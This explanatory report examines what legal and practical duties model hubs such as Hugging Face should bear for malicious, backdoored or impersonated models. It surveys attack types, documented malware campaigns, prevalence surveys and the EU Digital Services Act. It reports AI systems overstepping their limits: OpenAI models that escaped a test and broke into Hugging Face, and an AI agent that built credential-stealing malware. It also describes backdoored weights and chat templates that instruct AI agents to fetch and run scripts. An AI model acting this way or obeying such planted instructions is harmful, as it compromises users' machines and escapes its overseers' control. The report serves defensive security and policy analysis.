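# What duties model hosting platforms should bear for tampered or backdoored models

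## Model hubs and the ways a hosted model can be tampered with

A model hub is a website where people upload AI models for others to download and run. Most of these models are shared as open weights, meaning that the numbers that make up the trained model are published for anyone to use. Hugging Face, a company founded in New York in 2016, runs by far the largest hub; OpenCSG and ModelScope are smaller ones. Anyone with an account can upload, and new models arrive too fast for anyone to inspect each one by hand.

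Some of these uploads are tampered models, meaning that someone has altered their files or behaviour without telling users. Every upload passes through the hub, so the hub is an obvious place to ask for scanning, proof of origin, takedown and warnings. Whether a given duty would help depends on what the hub can detect, which varies a good deal with the kind of tampering.

### What a hub does

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) traces model hubs back to the code-hosting sites that programmers have used since the late 1990s. SourceForge opened in 1999 and GitHub in 2008. People often call Hugging Face the GitHub of machine learning, and it resembles GitHub in how it stores files. Each model sits in a repository, a folder under version control, so the hub keeps earlier versions of the files and visitors can look up what changed and when. According to Hugging Face's documentation,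 a repository can also include a model card, a page where the uploader describes the model's uses and limits.

A programmer who distrusts a piece of source code can read it, but nobody can check a model file that way. Model files are binary and run to gigabytes, and in a few cases terabytes, according to *Xet*, Hugging Face's documentation of its storage system.

A hub also influences which models people find. It displays download counts and likes, lists trending models, and gives some accounts verification badges. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, warn that users may trust a model because of these signals and switch off protections if it looks popular. Because the hub itself ranks the models, it could bear a duty for the ranking even where it has no duty to inspect the files that uploaders supply.

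Sometimes the hub also runs the model, and so takes on the risks of running it. A visitor to Hugging Face can try many models in the browser, call them over the internet, or use them inside small hosted applications called Spaces. Researchers at the security company Wiz used a malicious model file to run their own code inside Hugging Face's computing environment. Hugging Face has since fixed the flaw.

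Security researcher Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Around the start of the year, Siddiq and colleagues had counted 2,107,935, compared with 192,556 on OpenCSG and 68,736 on ModelScope. If the two Hugging Face counts cover the same thing, the platform has been gaining about 3,500 repositories a day. When Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the chipmaker would buy the company, he said that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use it.

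On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to a staff retention scheme, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). As of 4 December, the deal still needed regulatory clearance, and the companies were aiming to close it in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has been asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to the Reuters report quoted in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

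The sale matters to the question of duties because it affects the hub's budget and its independence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, puts Hugging Face's annualised revenue at $150 million, or about $46 a year for each public model. That would not pay for a skilled person to spend even an hour checking each upload, though Nvidia could pay for much more. Huang promises that the platform will stay open to every model builder. He also describes Nvidia as its largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models, so Nvidia would be applying the hub's rules to its own uploads as well as its competitors'.

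### What a repository contains and what happens on loading

In a typical language-model repository, the weights take up nearly all the space. A short configuration file gives the type of network and the number and sizes of its layers. The repository usually also has a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, marking where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Some repositories also include Python code.

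Suppose a user loads such a model with transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library. The user's program names the repository, and the library downloads the files and keeps a copy on the user's disk. It reads the configuration, builds an empty network of the right shape, and fills it with the numbers from the weights file. After that, each message from the user goes through the chat template before it reaches the model. Later loads can use the copy on disk, so deleting a repository from the hub does not protect people who have already downloaded it.

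The optional Python code is used to build the network. The transformers library includes code for common designs, but a researcher who invents a new one has to supply code that defines it, or every user would have to rebuild the design by hand. The library runs this supplied code only if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code. The code then has the same privileges as the user's other programs, so it can read their files or open a network connection. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74 per cent of the total, and in 3.2 per cent of those on OpenCSG and 4.65 per cent on ModelScope. On two small collections of research models, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, every repository relied on it. The share on Hugging Face is low but includes prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1, their worked example of a model that needs the option.

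Whether opening the weights file is itself dangerous depends on its format. Three formats matter here.

Pickle is Python's general-purpose format for saving objects to disk, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes it as the default for PyTorch, a major framework for building models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. A researcher explained to CyberScoop that Python carries out these instructions one by one as it reads them, without first checking that the whole file is sound. An instruction can call a function unrelated to the model, such as one that starts a program giving an attacker control of the machine. The file may therefore do damage even if it fails to finish loading. Security engineers have known this for years, yet Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) still described the use of pickle by major frameworks as pervasive.

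The main remedy is the safetensors format. Its files contain only blocks of numbers, known as tensors, and a description of them, so loading one runs no code. The loader also rejects a file if its declared tensors do not fill it exactly, which prevents stray data at the end. These protections cover only the loading of the weights. A repository with safetensors weights can still include Python code and a chat template, and the weights themselves can still make the model misbehave.

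People commonly use the GGUF format to run language models on their own computers, with programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio. A single GGUF file holds a header, a table of metadata that includes the chat template, a table of the tensors, and the weights, in that order. According to Düzgün, these programs read only the parts of the file that the header points to. An attacker can therefore append data after the last tensor, and the model will load and answer as before.

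### Five kinds of tampering

A scanner can find only what is in a file. Some tampering leaves nothing there that a scanner could recognise, and people discover it only by running the model on the right input. In other cases, the sign of tampering is who uploaded the model.

An attacker can put a payload in a pickle file or in the repository's Python code, where it runs when a user loads the model. ReversingLabs, a security company, found two pickle models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code and that the hub's scanners had not marked as unsafe. Any duty to scan uploads starts from this case, because the upload must contain the harmful instructions for the attack to work, however well the attacker disguises them. The hub also has its own reason to scan, since it opens many of these files on its own machines.

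**Altered templates and hidden bytes.** The attacker alters the model file without changing the weights. In the campaign that Düzgün named Mir2k, someone appended a Windows program to GGUF files and later rewrote the chat templates so that the model would begin its answers with a command that, if the user runs it, unpacks the program. Both changes leave evidence in the file, but the hidden bytes are easier to find. The tensor table fixes where the model data ends, so a scanner can calculate that point and flag anything beyond it. A malicious template is harder to detect because it can follow every rule of the template language. Templates normally add text to the conversation, so a checker has to judge whether the particular text belongs there. Mir2k's operator changed the templates days after uploading the models, so a hub that scanned templates only on first upload would have missed the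 malicious versions.

**Behaviour trained into the weights.** An attacker can train a model further on chosen examples to give it a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a condition like a date. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs until a request mentions one particular company, and then leave a security hole in the code. A duty to scan files would do almost nothing to catch this kind of tampering, because the file contains only numbers in a valid format and the trigger is not written out anywhere in it. Comparing the weights with those of the original model shows that they differ, but honest further training changes them too. The remaining options are testing the model's behaviour, which may miss the backdoor if the tester does not know the trigger, and evidence about who trained the model and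 on what data.

Two other kinds of tampering are easy to confuse with a trained-in backdoor. In the first, attackers build a trigger into a chat template. In the second campaign that Düzgün found, when a set phrase appeared in the user's message, the template added an instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. To the user this looks just like a trained-in backdoor, but anyone can read the trigger phrase in the template. In the second kind, attackers hide malware in the model's weights. Researchers have shown that they can store it in the least significant digits without changing the model's behaviour.

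In **impersonation**, the attacker publishes under a name that people mistake for someone else's. A repository posing as an OpenAI project reached Hugging Face's trending list before anyone discovered the malware in it, according to Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*. If the hub allows it, an attacker can also register a name that a publisher gave up by closing or renaming its account. Programs that still use the old address may then download whatever the attacker puts there. The evidence of impersonation is in the publisher's identity, so the duties that can address it are to check who holds an account, set rules about names, and act quickly to take down impostors when the real publisher complains.

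Copying alone is weak evidence of tampering, because it is normal on a hub. When a well-known laboratory releases a model, volunteers upload converted and compressed versions within days. New custom-code repositories on Hugging Face peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, which Siddiq and colleagues link to the release of Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. An attacker can add a payload to a copy and present it as an improved version among many honest ones.

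**Attackers can hijack an account or the hub itself.** With a stolen password or access token, an attacker can replace the files in a popular repository, which keeps its name, reputation, badge and download count. Breaking into the hub could affect many more repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to get into part of the company's production systems and took several of its services' credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had altered public models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the intruder was a group of its own models that had escaped from a test.

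When an attacker hijacks a publisher's account, checking the account holder's name does not help, because the name is correct. Cryptographic signing could help. The publisher signs the model file with a key that the hub does not hold, and the user's software checks the signature. An attacker who has only the account password cannot produce a valid signature. Signing would also expose changes made after the file leaves the hub, on a mirror site or in a company's shared cache, where the hub's scans would not find them.

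These kinds of attack can be combined, since impersonation and hijacking help an attacker reach users but still require something harmful to deliver. The fake OpenAI repository contained malware that a scanner might have caught without any information about the uploader. When a backdoored model is published under a stolen name, the false identity may be the only thing anyone can notice.

### Covert tampering and open modification

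People use hubs mostly to change each other's models. They retrain models for new languages, compress them to fit smaller machines, rewrite their templates and remove their safeguards, and they usually announce it. In this report, a change counts as tampering only if users do not know about it. A model can therefore be harmful without having been tampered with, as in a case Gorwa and Veale describe. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher retrained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, uploaded the result to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan, and made a video about it. Hugging Face blocked access after some days of public argument. Nobody who downloaded the model was deceived about what it was. The dispute was over whether such a model should be available at all, and neither a malware scan nor proof of origin would have helped to settle it.

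Whether a change is a feature or an attack depends on what the uploader disclosed, which a hub cannot determine from the files alone. The same edit to a chat template may be a feature if the model card mentions it and an attack if it does not. An uploader who discloses one change may also have made others. Mir2k's operator described the two models as "uncensored", which appeals to people who want a model without safeguards, but did not mention the Windows program at the end of each file.

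## Recorded cases of malicious and impersonated models

Most public knowledge of attacks through model hubs comes from security companies and academic researchers who went looking for them and published what they found, sometimes alongside a scanner they had built. If Hugging Face catches and removes a malicious upload itself, the case may never become public. Published cases are therefore a poor measure of how often the hub's own checks work, though they are good evidence of what attackers do.

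### First finds, 2024 and 2025

In 2024 the software security company JFrog flagged about 100 models on Hugging Face. About a fifth of them opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere run commands on the user's machine. DeepLearning.AI's article *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that, according to JFrog, other security researchers might have uploaded some of them. JFrog's headline used the term "silent backdoor", and security companies often use "backdoor" for a program that gives an outsider access to a machine. The payload was ordinary code that ran when the model was loaded, not behaviour trained into the weights.

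Later that year, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) reported a much wider search in *Models Are Codes*. They ran their scanner, MalHug, for three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It found 91 malicious models, published between March 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 76 were pickle files and 15 used a feature of the Keras framework that lets a model carry custom code. Nine datasets also had malicious loading scripts, including one that stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser.

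Some of the 91 models are hard to classify. The account star23 uploaded ten that opened reverse shells to addresses in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, but it labelled them as being for research and warned people not to download them. Zhao and colleagues still treat them as a serious risk because they connected to outside servers when loaded.

In early 2025, ReversingLabs found two pickle models that also opened reverse shells. The company thought their maker was more likely testing a way past the scanners than attacking anyone.

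### Impostors in the spring of 2026

On 30 March, Ali (2026) reported a fake version of Qwen2, one of Alibaba's open models, that had been on Hugging Face for three days and had 108 downloads (*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*). The repository contained no weights, only a ten-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell to a rented Amazon server in Singapore. Hugging Face removed it. On 5 May, Ali reported another pickle model, which collected information about the user's machine and contacted outside servers. According to *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026), Hugging Face had already marked that model as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

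Two days later the security company HiddenLayer found the fake OpenAI repository. Its uploader had copied the model card of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows the script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The malicious code was outside the model files and ran only if the user followed the instruction.

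The repository had reached first place on the trending list. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), it gathered about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and both numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two machine-generated patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April, most of them named after well-known models. Hugging Face removed the fake repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

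### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July, an intruder used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face, exploiting two flaws in how the company automatically processes uploaded datasets. The flaws let the dataset run code on one of the company's machines, and from there the intruder moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, and afterwards analysed a log of more than 17,000 events.

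Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI said its own models had carried it out. According to Cardiet (2026), in *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on an internal hacking benchmark, and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse such tasks.

Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It was more definite about its own software, saying it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. The company announced this within days of the intrusion, while it was still working out whether customer data had been affected, and it did not describe how it had checked the models. An outsider would need copies or fingerprints of the files from before July to confirm the finding.

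### The autumn 2026 campaigns

Pluto Security, another security company, uncovered a campaign that began in September 2026 and spanned 31 repositories under seven accounts. Antipov (2026) describes how it worked in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The attacker presented the uploads as small test versions of Qwen2, aimed at people who run models on GPU servers. Anyone who loaded one with trust_remote_code enabled got a hidden cryptocurrency miner and, in some versions, a reverse shell. The most popular repository contained no model but had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Hugging Face's automatic checks had not flagged it.

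Pluto found the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the linked accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. A copy of the main repository was still available when Antipov's article came out on 31 October.

On 24 November JFrog detected a campaign that it believes, with high confidence, an AI agent had built. The agent was ARTEX, an offensive hacking system running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It uploaded a fake Llama model whose code stole credentials from the machine that loaded it and posted them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds later the agent tested the model on itself, which published its own API key and database password. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), Hugging Face disabled all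 13 repositories the same day and JFrog found no data from a real victim. Nine of the repositories were malformed trial uploads, and two others seem, from their names, to have been places to store stolen data.

Düzgün's scan, which uncovered Mir2k, followed two days later. Mir2k's two models had 1,946 downloads between them by 27 November. The program hidden in them could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. The account had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Presumably the account's owner meant to fill them once people began searching for those names. The other three models Düzgün found were identical copies uploaded by an account called timdedid, with 482 downloads. Their chat template tried to make an AI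 agent download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has reported what it did.

The five models had 2,428 downloads in total on 27 November. By the next day, Hugging Face had disabled the models and the count had reached 2,807, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026). On 29 November, one of timdedid's files was still on Ollama, another site for downloading models. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) matched it to the malicious original by its cryptographic fingerprint and found 173 downloads there.

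Apart from the July intrusion, people outside Hugging Face brought all of these cases to public attention, partly because outsiders are more likely to publish what they find. But the fake OpenAI repository topped Hugging Face's own trending list, and Pluto's largest fake passed 28,000 downloads, so neither was obscure. A duty to act quickly on outside reports would have applied to nearly every case.

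### Tests, attacks and victims

A researcher's test upload can contain the same code as a real attack. There is no reason for a scanner to treat the two differently, since a user who loads a "test" that opens a reverse shell has still given a stranger access. But the difference matters a lot when estimating harm. The fake OpenAI repository, the Qwen2 miners and Mir2k's models were disguised and built to steal or to make money, so it is safe to call them attacks. JFrog's 100 models and MalHug's 91 include both attacks and tests. Zhao and colleagues reviewed their finds by hand and concluded that some were researchers' experiments that posed no direct harm.

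Download counts are an even weaker guide to harm. One server may fetch the same model many times, scanners download models to inspect them, and an attacker can inflate the number, as probably happened with the fake OpenAI repository. A person who downloads a malicious file may also never trigger it. Mir2k's hidden program, for example, stayed dormant unless the user ran the command the model printed, and people who downloaded before 26 November got a version that did not print it. Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 victims in his headline, but KIberblick points out that he writes in his own text that downloads are not people, and that the number of infected machines is unknown.

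The Qwen2 campaign offers the best evidence of actual victims. Pluto's researchers saw nine machines, probably from a single cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in. Antipov reports that Pluto estimated the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency, or about 16 cents per download. This suggests that few downloads led to a machine that mined for long. However, the attacker may have had other wallets, and the money would not reflect any use of the reverse shells.

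Hugging Face's download count can also understate an attack's reach, since it excludes copies on Ollama, mirror sites or a company's shared storage.

### How common malicious models are

Four surveys report both how many models they searched and how many were malicious. Two are MalHug and Düzgün's scan. The other two, both from 2026, loaded models in a controlled environment and observed what they did. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) covers PyTorch and Keras models and confirmed every find by hand. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, checked recent uploads in many formats.

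| Survey | Searched on Hugging Face | Malicious | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 models, over three months in 2024 | 91 | 12.9 |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* | 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models | 23 | 29.5 |
| Ali and Case | 105,000 models uploaded from 25 March to 5 May 2026 | 41 | 39.0 |
| Düzgün | 3,273,389 repositories, on 26 November 2026 | 5 | 0.15 |

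The highest rate is more than 250 times the lowest. The surveys counted different things, so this gap doesn't show that Hugging Face became far safer between May and November.

Düzgün's five are GGUF models with poisoned templates or hidden bytes. He was not looking for the malicious pickle files or Python scripts that make up most of the other counts. According to Faisal, only 226,310 of the repositories in Düzgün's total were GGUF repositories, so most could not have contained a poisoned GGUF file. Counting only GGUF repositories raises the rate to 2.2 per 100,000. MalHug's denominator needs a smaller correction. Zhao and colleagues listed 760,999 models and excluded those with restricted access, leaving the denominator of 705,991. Of these, 133,058 were empty repositories, and without them the rate is 15.9 per 100,000.

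The counts also differ in timing. Düzgün counted what was online on a single day, two days after Hugging Face disabled JFrog's 13 repositories. Ali and Case focused on new uploads, which the hub and outside researchers had less time to find and remove. Their 41 models came from a 42-day period, or about one a day. That rate may be the most useful figure for a hub, which has to deal with uploads as they arrive. But they single out only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so the rate of serious attacks could be much lower.

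Each survey probably missed some malicious models. Zhao and colleagues could not see restricted models, and they acknowledge that their list of dangerous functions may be incomplete and that they could have missed disguised code. The *Lifecycle-Aware* survey left out about 12 per cent of its models, which needed extra software to run. Ali and Case's tool misses a payload that stays inactive while being observed. Düzgün's snapshot excludes everything Hugging Face had already taken down. So each figure is a lower bound on the number of models containing malicious code, among the kinds of model its survey covered. The number of attacks could be lower than the figure, because some of the models were tests.

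### No confirmed harm from a trained-in backdoor

None of these is a confirmed case of a backdoor in a model's weights harming a user. In the closest case, timdedid's models reacted to the words "What is", but the trigger was in the chat template rather than the weights.

This is weak evidence that such backdoors are rare, because none of the four surveys was designed to find one. Ali and Case's tool, for example, runs a model on a generated input and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. A backdoored coding assistant that writes insecure code makes no unusual requests, even if the input contains its trigger. Victims may not report these backdoors either, because someone who finds a security hole in code that a model wrote will probably assume it was an ordinary mistake.

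The best-known example of tampered weights on a hub is PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration by the French company Mithril Security. Mithril edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. It uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, with one letter missing, and then publicised what it had done. The edited model scored almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the change. But the model had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked it about the Moon landing could see that something was wrong.

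## What European law requires of a company that hosts models

European law mainly regulates what a model hub does once it learns of a bad file. It does not oblige the hub to scan uploads for malicious code. The hub must take reports from the public, decide on them and explain its decisions. If it ignores a bad file it knows about, it can lose its protection against lawsuits over users' uploads.

Most of these rules come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which applies directly in every EU member state. It covers any hosting service that has a significant number of users in the EU or targets people there, wherever the company is based, so American and Chinese hubs can fall under it. The Act bars member states from adding their own rules on the subjects it covers, so a new duty on hubs to scan uploads would probably have to come from the EU itself.

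### The hosting exemption

Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a company that stores files for its users is not liable for an illegal file it does not know about. If someone sues for damages, the company must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once it finds out, it keeps the exemption only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the file or block access to it. The Act sets no specific deadline.

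A hub that loses this safe harbour is not automatically liable. The Act specifies only when a host cannot be liable, and other EU and national laws determine when it is. A user whose passwords were stolen through a malicious model would usually still have to show that the hub was at fault and that this fault caused the loss, and courts in Germany and Spain might decide the same case differently.

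The hub's knowledge has to concern a particular file, so Hugging Face's general awareness that some people upload malware does not count. Specific knowledge can come from an outside report or from the hub's own checks, so a hub that scans files and leaves the suspicious ones up takes a risk. For example, a victim of the pickle model that Ali reported in May 2026 could argue that Hugging Face knew enough to act, because it had already marked the model as unsafe. An automatic flag is weak proof of knowledge, because scanners also flag harmless files, but a hub would lower this risk if it blocked each flagged file until someone had looked at it.

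Under Article 7, a host does not lose the exemption merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content, provided it does so diligently and in good faith. This addresses the worry that a hub which scans its uploads will count as knowing everything it stores. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, a diligent host that uses automated tools should take reasonable steps to keep the tools' error rate as low as possible.

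Article 8 forbids any general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store or to search for signs of illegal activity. A national law requiring hubs to check every upload for anything illegal would plainly breach it. It is less clear whether a court would object to a duty to check one file format for one kind of danger, such as pickle files that start other programs. The check would be narrow, but the hub would have to run it on every uploaded pickle file.

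Authorities can still order a hub to act against particular files. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, confirmed in June 2026 that a host can have a duty to automatically block identified illegal information and its equivalents, according to *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, by the law firm Matheson. On this reading, an authority could order Ollama to block every file with the same cryptographic fingerprint as timdedid's model, but probably could not order it to find malware that nobody has yet identified.

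### Whether a tampered model is illegal content

The Act defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, either in itself or through its connection with an activity. A model file can qualify because the form of the information does not matter, but some other law has to make it illegal.

A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems already requires member states to criminalise distributing programs designed mainly to break into computers or damage them, if the distributor intends them for that use. The password stealer in the fake OpenAI repository and the reverse shells in the Qwen2 campaign both fit this description.

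It is harder to tell whether researchers' test uploads are illegal, because the offence depends on intent. Whoever ran the account star23, which labelled its reverse shells as research, may have acted lawfully. A hub does not have to settle this, since it can also remove whatever breaks its own terms. Hugging Face's content policy of August 2023, which Gorwa and Veale reproduce, banned malware and code designed to gain unauthorised access, whatever the uploader's purpose. Impersonation may also be illegal without any malware, for example if the uploader infringes a publisher's trademark.

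The 2013 directive fits a dormant backdoor trained into the weights less well, because it targets programs whose main purpose is an attack, and a backdoored model works normally nearly all the time. A prosecutor could argue that someone who trained a coding assistant to leave security holes, intending to exploit them, had made a tool for breaking into computers. If the trigger only made the model recommend a certain brand or misstate a fact, there might be no offence. Publishing PoisonGPT's false claim about the Moon landing, for example, is not a crime.

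Gorwa and Veale discuss the similar problem of models that have memorised illegal material. They compare such a model to a compressed file. If anyone can get the material out with a simple enough prompt, hosting the model amounts to hosting the material. By the same reasoning, a backdoor would be hard to treat as illegal content while only the attacker knows the trigger, but much easier once the trigger is public. No European court appears to have ruled on this.

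In practice the hub's knowledge matters more than the classification. Even if a backdoored model is illegal from the day someone uploads it, the hub keeps its exemption until it has specific evidence. The file looks normal, so that evidence will nearly always have to come from someone who has found the trigger and can show others how to reproduce the behaviour.

### Reports, reasons and complaints

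Under Article 16, every hub must let anyone report a file electronically. A full report includes an explanation of why the file is illegal, its exact address, the reporter's name and email, and a statement that the reporter believes the claims are true. The hub must confirm receipt, decide on the report in a timely and objective way, and tell the reporter what it decided and how to challenge the decision. The report gives the hub legal knowledge of the file if a diligent host could recognise the illegality from it "without a detailed legal examination".

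Security companies' reports should usually pass this test, because they name the repository and show what the code does. A user who writes only that a model "behaves strangely" has probably not given the hub knowledge of anything.

If the hub removes a file, makes it less visible or closes the account, Article 17 requires it to give the uploader its reasons. It must state the facts it relied on, the law or rule it applied, whether it used automated tools, and how to appeal. The duty applies even when the uploader is almost certainly a criminal, as long as the hub has contact details. The exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content would not cover a single poisoned model. The reasons need only be as specific as is reasonable in the circumstances, so a hub could presumably withhold details that would help an attacker evade its scanner. A warning label is not among the restrictions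 in Article 17, so a hub can apparently mark a file as unsafe without giving formal reasons.

Hubs above a certain size must also hear appeals. For at least six months after a decision, the uploader or the person who reported the file can complain free of charge, and the hub cannot use software alone to decide the complaint. Either of them can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide and whose decision does not bind the hub. If the hub loses, it pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable costs. A user who loses pays the hub's costs only if they acted in bad faith. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes a clause in Hugging Face's content policy that offers EU users this route.

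These appeals give a hub a financial reason to avoid false alarms. Suppose a hub receives 3,500 new repositories a day and scans one file in each. A scanner that wrongly flags one file in a thousand would produce more than 1,200 false alarms a year, and each one that led to a removal could end in a dispute at the hub's expense.

Articles 22 and 23 also matter for malware, though legislators had other content in mind. Under Article 22, national regulators can give "trusted flagger" status to organisations with proven expertise in a kind of illegal content, and platforms must then prioritise their reports. Outsiders brought nearly all the known malicious models to public attention, so a security organisation established in the EU and independent of the platforms would be a natural candidate. Article 23 requires platforms to warn and then suspend users who frequently upload manifestly illegal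 content. This would do little to stop someone like the operator of the Qwen2 miners, who used several accounts and would have moved on before the warning arrived. The hub can still close such accounts immediately under its own terms.

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires all but small hosts to publish a yearly report on their moderation, including indicators of how accurate their automated tools are and how often they may be wrong. A hub that scans for malware and acts on the results should therefore be publishing something close to its scanner's false-positive rate, which could be useful evidence.

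### Which duties depend on a hub's size

The Act adds duties in layers.

| Kind of hub | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any hub | Take and decide on reports; give uploaders reasons (Articles 16 and 17) |
| A hub that is not a small firm | Publish moderation reports; hear complaints; give trusted flaggers priority; suspend repeat offenders; disclose the main criteria behind recommendations (15, 20 to 23, 27) |
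| A hub that is not a small firm and lets consumers make contracts with traders | Check who the traders are; tell buyers about illegal products (30 and 32) |
| A hub with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission designates it | Assess and reduce risks to society; pay for independent audits (33 onwards) |

The EU defines a small firm as one with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Hugging Face, with annualised revenue of about $150 million, is well over that limit. A volunteer-run hub would probably be under it, and would have few duties beyond those in the first row.

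Hugging Face almost certainly falls short of the threshold of 45 million users in the EU. Huang counts more than 18 million users worldwide, but the Act also includes people who visit without an account, so his figure is not enough to show this. Gorwa and Veale cite an estimate of 18 million visits a month in 2023, when the site had about 300,000 model repositories. It now has nearly 11 times as many. If visits have grown at the same rate, there are about 196 million a month. To reach the threshold, 23 per cent of those visits would have to come from the EU, each from a different person. Monthly download counts are higher, but the Act counts people and organisations, and one program can download a model thousands of times.

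A published user count would remove the doubt, and Article 24 requires platforms other than small firms to publish their average number of monthly EU users every six months. Gorwa and Veale found that GitHub did so, reporting 11 to 12 million in August 2023, but Hugging Face did not. The Commission may use other information to designate a platform that publishes no figure. In August 2026 it designated three more services, but not Hugging Face, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

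The third row of the table is the most relevant to tampered models because it contains the Act's nearest equivalents to proof of origin and recall. Article 30 requires an online marketplace to collect each trader's name, address, identity document and payment details, and to make its best efforts to check them. Article 32 requires the marketplace to contact consumers who bought an illegal product in the previous six months, or to publish a notice if it does not have their contact details.

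These articles probably do not apply to most of what a hub does, because its users download free files and buy nothing from the uploader. EU law defines a distance contract by reference to an organised scheme for selling goods or providing services at a distance, and a free download fits that definition poorly. One could still argue that the articles cover some models, because Hugging Face lets a publisher, which may be a company, require users to accept a licence and share their contact details before they download, and that looks like a contract. But the publisher of a model that thousands of companies run usually does not have to prove its identity to the hub, as a shop selling phone chargers through an online marketplace must do to the marketplace.

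Size also determines who enforces the Act. The Commission supervises designated platforms, and national authorities supervise the others (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Gorwa and Veale list Hugging Face as based in the United States and France, which suggests that the French regulator, Arcom, is mainly responsible for supervising it.

The Commission has nevertheless taken an interest in Hugging Face. The research group AI Forensics alleged in *Unmoderated by Design* that the company does little to stop people from using its hosted applications to make sexual images of others without their consent. On 30 July 2026 the Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, according to Brandstätter's *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (2026). No formal step appears to have followed. The allegations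 concern what openly offered models can do, so even a formal case might not address tampering.

### The rulings that narrow the exemption

Between December 2025 and July 2026, the Court of Justice ruled three times against broad readings of the hosting exemption. All three cases arose under the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, the Digital Services Act's predecessor. Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca (2026) point out in *When Hosting Becomes Doing* that the rulings also matter for the Act, because it took over the Directive's liability rules largely unchanged.

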